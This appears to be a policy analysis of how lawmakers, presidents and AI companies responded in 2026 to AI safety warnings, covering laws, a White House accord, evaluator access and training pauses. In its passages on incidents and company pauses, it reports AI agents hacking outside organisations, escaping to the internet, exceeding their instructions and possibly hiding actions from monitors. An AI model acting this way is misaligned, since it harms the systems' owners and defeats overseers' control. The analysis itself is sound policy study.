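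New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Hinton and Bengio backed the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is stricter than California's, and added an oversight office within its financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027.

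Illinois followed with SB 315, which Trahan's office had listed with the California and New York laws by late July 2026. Coxon's later resignation therefore did not prompt it. Illinois legislators had two earlier laws to copy and did not need a new warning to act, although the warnings behind those laws may have influenced them indirectly.

In both California and New York, scientists' support helped get an ambitious bill through the legislature, but the governor's objections led to a disclosure law instead. A developer that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it may not break any of these laws.

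### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

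Warnings of catastrophe did not prompt the EU's AI Act. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Governments began adding some in 2022, and ChatGPT then made them a central issue. But the pause letter of March 2023 had a traceable effect. Within a month, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the law replied with their own open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and promised rules for it. The final law's preamble lists loss of control and models that copy themselves among the risks that providers should consider.

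France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct in November 2023, partly to protect European start-ups. They failed, but negotiators reserved the heaviest duties for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice now explains how providers can comply, and companies that refuse to sign it must still obey the law. European supporters only had to add to a large AI bill that was already being negotiated when the warnings came, an advantage American legislators lacked.

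### The United Kingdom

In Britain, warnings about catastrophic AI risk have drawn political attention but have not produced a law. The government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where ministers discussed loss of control at length, but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he would not rush to regulate. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and named no bill.

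The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed a bill to regulate AI because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By the end of that year, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Coxon's resignation prompted further calls for action, but Britain still has no frontier AI law.

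A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, and no president can veto it, so American-style gridlock cannot explain the absence of a law. Ministers had heard the warnings, had promised to act on them and had the votes, but they chose to put investment and relations with Washington first.

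## How presidents and ministers respond

Presidents and prime ministers who cannot get a law through the legislature, or do not want one, can still call company heads to a meeting, sign a joint promise with them, give orders to their own officials, direct regulators to use existing laws, and negotiate with other states. In late September 2026, as the Senate's talks on an AI safety bill stalled, the Trump administration announced an AI dialogue with China, and four days later the president signed a safety accord with six companies. Such measures can be quick because few people have to agree to them, but this also means that few people can stop a leader from dropping them.

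### Two responses from 2023

An American executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only where Congress has given the president that power. Joe Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, and to share the results of their safety tests.

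Biden's stated reasons for the order were fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. He did not mention extinction, though the order covered models that could use deception to evade human control. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told AP that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about. Because these other influences are on record, the order can be credited only partly to expert warnings.

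Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The commerce department had proposed a rule to require regular reporting but had not finalized it, so the revocation ended the reporting duty without a vote in Congress. The government's AI Safety Institute survived, although the new administration removed "safety" from its name.

In the Bletchley Declaration, agreed at Rishi Sunak's summit on 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and to meet again, but took on no duties. The declaration's link to the warnings is unusually clear, because Sunak had quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in a speech the week before, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep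 over the risk.

No government withdrew from the Bletchley declaration, but leaders moved on to other priorities. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Britain's safety institute, which Sunak had launched at Bletchley, was still testing frontier models in 2026 under a new name. This fits Anthony Downs's observation that agencies tend to outlast the enthusiasm that led to their creation.

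### The June 2026 order on testing

Seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order that restored part of it in a weaker form. He had shelved a first draft less than two weeks earlier, but senior aides persuaded him that the government could not put off a framework forever, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The draft would have given officials access to the most advanced models 90 days before public release, and the signed version shortened this to 30 days.

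Under Trump's order, companies can refuse to hand over a model for review, and they do not need a licence or approval to release it, as Clark explains in *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight*. Clark takes the 30-day period to end when the model is released to trusted partners, which would let officials see it earlier than if the period ended with the public release. Biden's order required companies to report on their training and test results, whereas Trump's offers officials direct access to the model if the company agrees.

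The order seems to have been mainly a response to the threat of hacking. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Its other provisions fit that reading because they protect against people who use AI to attack computers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have better access to defensive tools. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not prompt the order, which came more than a month earlier. The review might not have prevented that attack anyway, since it began during one of OpenAI's internal tests and not after a release.

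Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Newsday reports. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that it was a step in the right direction. He thought the government also needed the power to block the release of systems that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

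### How the White House accord came about

In August 2026 some of Trump's officials wanted to go further and had taken up a proposal for a body that would test advanced AI models for security risks before release. It was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump in a mid-August phone call that he opposed it. David Sacks and Elon Musk favoured a looser arrangement modelled on the film industry's trade association. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* takes this account from a Politico report based partly on unnamed sources, and adds that the White House said it was still considering every option.

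The full reports on the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development came next. Trump was hostile at first, and on 14 September he dismissed the alarm as a hoax. Vance suspected that some calls for regulation were a "Trojan horse" for companies that stood to gain from the rules, according to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, an article on a Vietnamese news site.

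The accord began ten days later, on 24 September, at the state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other. They talked about concerns over AI regulation (NDTV, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*). Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang gathered support for it.

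The evidence for Zuckerberg's role is fairly good. Gold relied on one source at first and then confirmed the story with two more. Politico's reporters spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also shaped the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). All of these sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted Zuckerberg to get the credit, but the two newsrooms arrived at the same account.

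On 29 September Trump and the executives agreed the accord over lunch at the White House. Hinton and Bengio's paper on automated research came out four days after the state dinner, so it cannot have given Zuckerberg the idea. Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents could have contributed, because both had made regulation more likely. But the people who started the draft were worried about regulation, and its main author had already argued against a tougher regulator. Most plausibly, the incidents and warnings created pressure for rules, and Zuckerberg offered the president a milder alternative. If so, the warnings helped bring about the accord, but the accord may also have taken the place of something stronger.

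### What the signatories promised

The accord's full title is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. It has about 300 words on one page and signatures on a second. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording. The signatories declare that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and they commit to four "layers of controls and audits".

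| Layer | What each company promised | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their makers intended) in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack systems or enter them in unintended ways | How alarming a result must be before the company has to act |
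| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and see that any problems are fixed | Whether the team can halt a training run or a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, which tests to use and how often |
| Board committee | Give independent directors the job of overseeing the controls, receiving the reports and making sure problems are fixed | What happens if the directors and the chief executive disagree |

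The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If one developer set its controls to stop a model at the first sign of unauthorised hacking, and another set them only to record the event for later study, both could pass the audit. Business Standard notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually fix this, but they would be writing the standards themselves.

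The four layers also don't address the speed of AI development. Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk had all spoken in favour of pacing frontier development earlier in September, while Zuckerberg thought each laboratory should set its own pace and Huang rejected calls for a pause. Their accord is consistent with Zuckerberg's and Huang's positions. No company promised to slow down, to stop if its controls failed, or to give the government the auditor's findings.

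The accord clearly reflects the summer's incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's language on hacking to the incidents that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed, four of them at Anthropic. The fear of extinction had no comparable influence on the four layers, although the document Trump signed does include "alignment", until recently a specialist term.

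The signatories also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring read this as declining to support legislation straight away. Supporters of a law can still quote the six companies, which have now said in writing that these controls are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The companies will find it harder to argue later that an identical legal duty would be unworkable.

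### Who signed and who only attended

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Reports differ on whether Altman or OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, but it was almost certainly Brockman. Business Standard names him based on the signed document that Trump posted, and Hindustan Times and Mascellino name him too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman gave the keynote speech at OpenAI's developer conference in Silicon Valley that day.

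Several other executives came to the lunch but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two leaders of the software company Palantir. AMD and Palantir are not known for training frontier models, so their signatures would have added little. Microsoft and Amazon matter more because both build models and run data centres other developers depend on. The Vietnamese account lists Nadella among the executives whose support Huang sought.

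It is also unclear how much of what the six companies promised was new. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI had also each pledged earlier in September to bring in outside evaluators, so for them the third layer largely repeats an existing promise. The accord was probably a bigger commitment for the companies that had made no such pledge.

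### The argument over self-policing

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. His officials most often justified leaving safety to the companies by citing competition with China. Trump's version of the argument was "Whoever wins AI wins". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal more cautiously that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that being first would leave the country better placed to deal with them, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

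Clayton's argument is reasonable if the main danger is a hostile government that controls a powerful AI system. It is much weaker if the danger is a system that nobody controls, because such a system would threaten Americans whichever country built it. In that case, rushing to build it first could increase the risk. People who disagree about self-policing are therefore often disagreeing about which danger is more likely.

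A second argument, which Trump made on 14 September, is that existing law is enough. He has a point. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers can be sued, and prosecutors have laws against hacking. Crowell & Moring say that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and foreign authorities are all pursuing AI companies increasingly aggressively. But most of these powers apply only after someone has been harmed. That works tolerably well for a data breach, because the victim can claim compensation and the company learns to be more careful. It does not work for a disaster that is too large for any company to pay for, or that leaves nobody to bring a claim.

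Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that responsibility belongs with "the people at the labs", who should produce solutions rather than alarm. He called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. But Anthropic, one of the signatories, also warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. This makes it harder to treat the warnings as something the company says only to the public, though it doesn't prove that the danger is great.

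The strongest evidence against self-policing appeared on the day of the lunch. While Altman was on stage, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had people who could see the problem but no one who could make the executives listen. The accord's internal team and board committee are supposed to have that power, but both remain inside the company. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him.

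Amodei and Zuckerberg both told reporters the accord was "a start", but they may have meant different things, since Amodei wants the industry to slow down and Zuckerberg does not. Sacks wrote as though the work was closer to finished, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

### What had followed by December

The accord sets no deadlines, so a company that had not chosen an auditor or formed a board committee by December would not have been late. The four layers also do not require companies to announce their appointments, so outsiders have to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

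The promise to meet regularly carries a legal risk, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over their alleged coordination to "pace" development. A president can tell the justice department not to bring such a case, but he cannot stop private parties from suing. The companies would need an act of Congress for dependable protection, which limits what any pact made at the White House can achieve.

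On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". He gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition, which only Congress can enact. The new usage is confusing because Trump applies the term to all AI, including the chatbot on a government website. If Congress adopted his meaning, a call to ban superintelligence would read like a call to ban AI altogether. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

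Trump said at the time of the lunch that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials under Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

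The group has 120 days from the announcement, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. The Wall Street Journal's account of the group's charter, summarised by Hindustan Times, suggests modest conclusions. Industry is to remain the main manager of risk. The officials will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. They could also suggest a new law, but their instructions do not include this.

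Trump said that the task force followed the "Historic White House Accord" and would ensure that America continued to lead, according to his announcement as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He did not present it as an answer to the warnings, but the plan to review incident reporting suggests that the summer's attacks influenced the charter.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation could have more serious consequences for the companies. The commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and can demand internal documents. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so neither that disclosure nor Coxon's resignation could have prompted it. The commission has no specific mandate over catastrophic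 risk, but it can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. Ferguson is now in an awkward position because he leads the commission while it investigates the industry and also helps to run a task force that defers to the industry.

### The Security Council and the dialogue with China

On 23 September 2026, the day before the state dinner, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that AI could endanger everyone, AP reported. Jack Clark of Anthropic had given the council a similar message in July 2023, at its first meeting on AI, which Britain had called. The speakers in 2026 were more senior, and there was new evidence of AI agents breaking into computer systems.

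A briefing puts a problem on the UN Security Council's agenda, but it does not commit any government to act. A binding resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member such as the United States. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the council a year earlier that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. Unless that position changes, further briefings are unlikely to lead to a binding resolution.

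Trump's government was more willing to deal with China directly. On 25 September, after the president's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which it said both sides had agreed to call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. A government that did not want to discuss the loss of control over future systems could use the broader name to keep the talks on other subjects, such as trade in chips. The difference may matter less than it appears to, however, since Trump uses "AI" and "super intelligence" interchangeably.

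The incident channel is the more practical of the two. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack. A trusted line to Washington would help them find out. The two governments could use it without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible or trusting each other on much else. By September 2026, escapes by AI agents had made such an accident easy to imagine. The channel is a more direct response to such incidents than to predictions of extinction.

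Recent talks between the United States and China showed both the promise and the fragility of such diplomacy. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later. The two governments set a deadline of November 2026 for the next exchange in the new dialogue. A meeting would show that they still want to talk, but the more important test will be whether either government uses the channel to report an incident it would prefer to keep quiet.

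## How AI companies respond

An AI company decides for itself when to train and release its models, but if it slows down alone, it may fall behind a less careful rival. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work anyway, usually after something had gone wrong, and both kept releasing new models.

### Why slowing down alone is costly

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented scores below combine profit and safety, with A's score first in each cell.

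| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If company B slows, company A gets 6 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A can change B's choice by promising to slow down for as long as B does, and to race otherwise. B can then no longer get 8 by racing while A holds back. Its options are now 6 for slowing or 3 for racing, so it slows. This works only if B believes that A would notice B racing and could respond in time, and that A will keep its promise even though A could get 8 by secretly breaking it.

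Imperfect monitoring can be enough. If A detects secret racing with probability *p*, B can expect 8(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 8 − 5*p*, from cheating, which is less than 6 if *p* is above 40%. But if an undetected lead were worth 12, as it might be once AI can improve itself, *p* would have to be above 67%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds something similar in a model of rival states, where cooperation lasts only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance.

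Executives' view of the danger also matters. If they thought the risk made winning the race worth only 5, they would still race against a rival that raced, but they would prefer to slow down if the rival did, and so would have no reason to cheat. A warning that convinced them of this risk could make an agreement much easier to keep.

When several companies each promise to pause only if all the others do, a single refusal can release the rest from the promise. Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause in June 2026 (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A blogger at Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" in *Same Song, New Ticker*, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

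### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's thread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also gone after targets nobody had told them to attack in the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

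Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 made little sense, because developers could not have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little about these dangers by studying them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so.

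His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In September, Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, which could provide the monitoring that a conditional promise requires. It did not promise to slow down by any particular amount.

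Amodei justified voluntary action by saying that legislation takes time and AI is moving quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

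The heads of the other large developers responded differently. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this backs the argument without proposing any policy. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping new capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

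Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but does not quote him. Mark Zuckerberg rejected the idea of acting together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, paraphrases Zuckerberg as telling developers to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. ETV Bharat reported in September that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Of these four executives, only Altman made a new commitment, which concerned access rather than speed.

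### Outside evaluators begin work

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing what was redacted.

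Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's other partners have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, for example, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

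In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR published this even though Anthropic might have preferred to keep it quiet. But Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers cannot fully check the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the evaluators but judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given them the full access it promised, because both had intellectual property to hide.

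It is less clear whether embedded evaluators have started work at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review of its internal system earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, which a permanent team could do.

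### What the companies stopped

Anthropic had held back a model, Mythos, before the summer's incidents. Amodei said in October that the company had withheld it from February to June 2026 and had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to Freedom Bunker, the stated reason was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

Most of the later pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Models often use tools and run code at this stage, so they have more opportunity to break out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) details its pauses in July and August. The table lists the pauses and withheld releases at OpenAI and Anthropic from July to December.

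| Company and date | Work stopped | Stated trigger | Condition for restarting | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident: Hugging Face attack | New security controls for each type of work | Varied; some runs resumed fairly quickly | Runs without such tools |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on its Astra model that fell short of stricter security rules | Internal test: Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability | A move to more secure systems | Much of it still on hold on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules |
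| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra test | Hardened systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| OpenAI, on hold by 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | Hugging Face attack and Astra test | More evidence from smaller runs that safeguards worked and models were aligned | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
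| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Apparently incidents: its models' breaches of three organisations | Unclear | Several weeks for the RL environments | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, 20 September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Incident: a research model gained limited internet access | Security tests and repairs | 11 days | Product launches, including GPT-6 Sol |
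| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test: it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Unclear | Open-ended | GPT-6 Astra remained available |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | None; Anthropic called the delay proactive | Satisfactory progress on safety and security by January | At least six weeks | Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
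| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Inadequate detection of misuse | Better misuse classifiers | Open-ended | Models already on sale |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities | None; an experiment to limit recursive self-improvement | None beyond the waiting period | 14 days per model | Safety research |

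Neither company attributed any of these steps to a public warning or a politician's demand. Most of the steps followed an incident or a worrying internal test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links OpenAI's August changes to the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results. In a statement quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Coxon spoke out after the July and August pauses, so he cannot have caused them.

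Companies have a reason to leave outside pressure out of their explanations, since admitting that it worked would invite more. The employees' letter of 28 July called for "pacing", and three weeks later OpenAI used the same word for its own slowdown. The letter did not start the slowdown, because the attack had forced OpenAI to stop work before the letter appeared, but it may have influenced how far the company went or how it explained itself.

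OpenAI's August measures included lasting changes as well as temporary pauses. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious type of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. It also says the security work caused great cost and delay. These are the company's own figures, but they describe a substantial change in conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms that smaller-scale training continued throughout.

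### How the September pause ended

Despite those measures, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error in September to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, then restarted both on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, the company described its new safeguards, which include offline training environments, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

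During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet. Some of the flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, also threatened other organisations. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, and that it repaired the weaknesses before restarting.

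Press accounts also connected this pause to another incident. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that OpenAI's agents had recently exceeded their instructions while collecting data from US government websites. OpenAI blamed the configuration error for the pause, though embarrassment over the government sites may have made a wider pause more likely. The pause did not stop the company's commercial launches. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, two days after the pause began and minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

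### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to assess because no visible event preceded it. Amodei said it was "not due to any safety or security incidents", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said the delay had allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

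Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they cannot tell how long the delay was. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run a copy. Anthropic probably did postpone something, since investors could sue over a false claim. But the prospectus also shows that the company had made at least part of this decision a month before Amodei presented it as a way of pacing AI.

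Six weeks is a significant delay if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. It seems less significant given METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. At that rate, a company could stop completely for six weeks in every twelve and still advance about as fast as before. Anthropic did not stop completely. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," and the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

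Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines self-improving AI needing six more generations to reach the level he fears, in which case six waits would add 84 days. Anthropic exempts safety research from the wait and decides for itself which research qualifies. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a first small step, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

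### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic weakened that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for slower progress. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

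Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is the dilemma in the payoff table. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone. The new policy also requires regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety.

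Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult. The new policy requires restraint only when the company has a large lead, which makes waiting relatively easy. If leads are as short as Amodei says, it may rarely have one. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change suggested methods for managing risk were falling behind AI's capabilities. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

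Both Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily stopped some work within six months of the change, which the publication Transformer had prematurely headlined "The end of voluntary pauses". But most of these pauses were short, and the companies decided when to end them. The old policy was stricter because it set the condition for stopping in advance.

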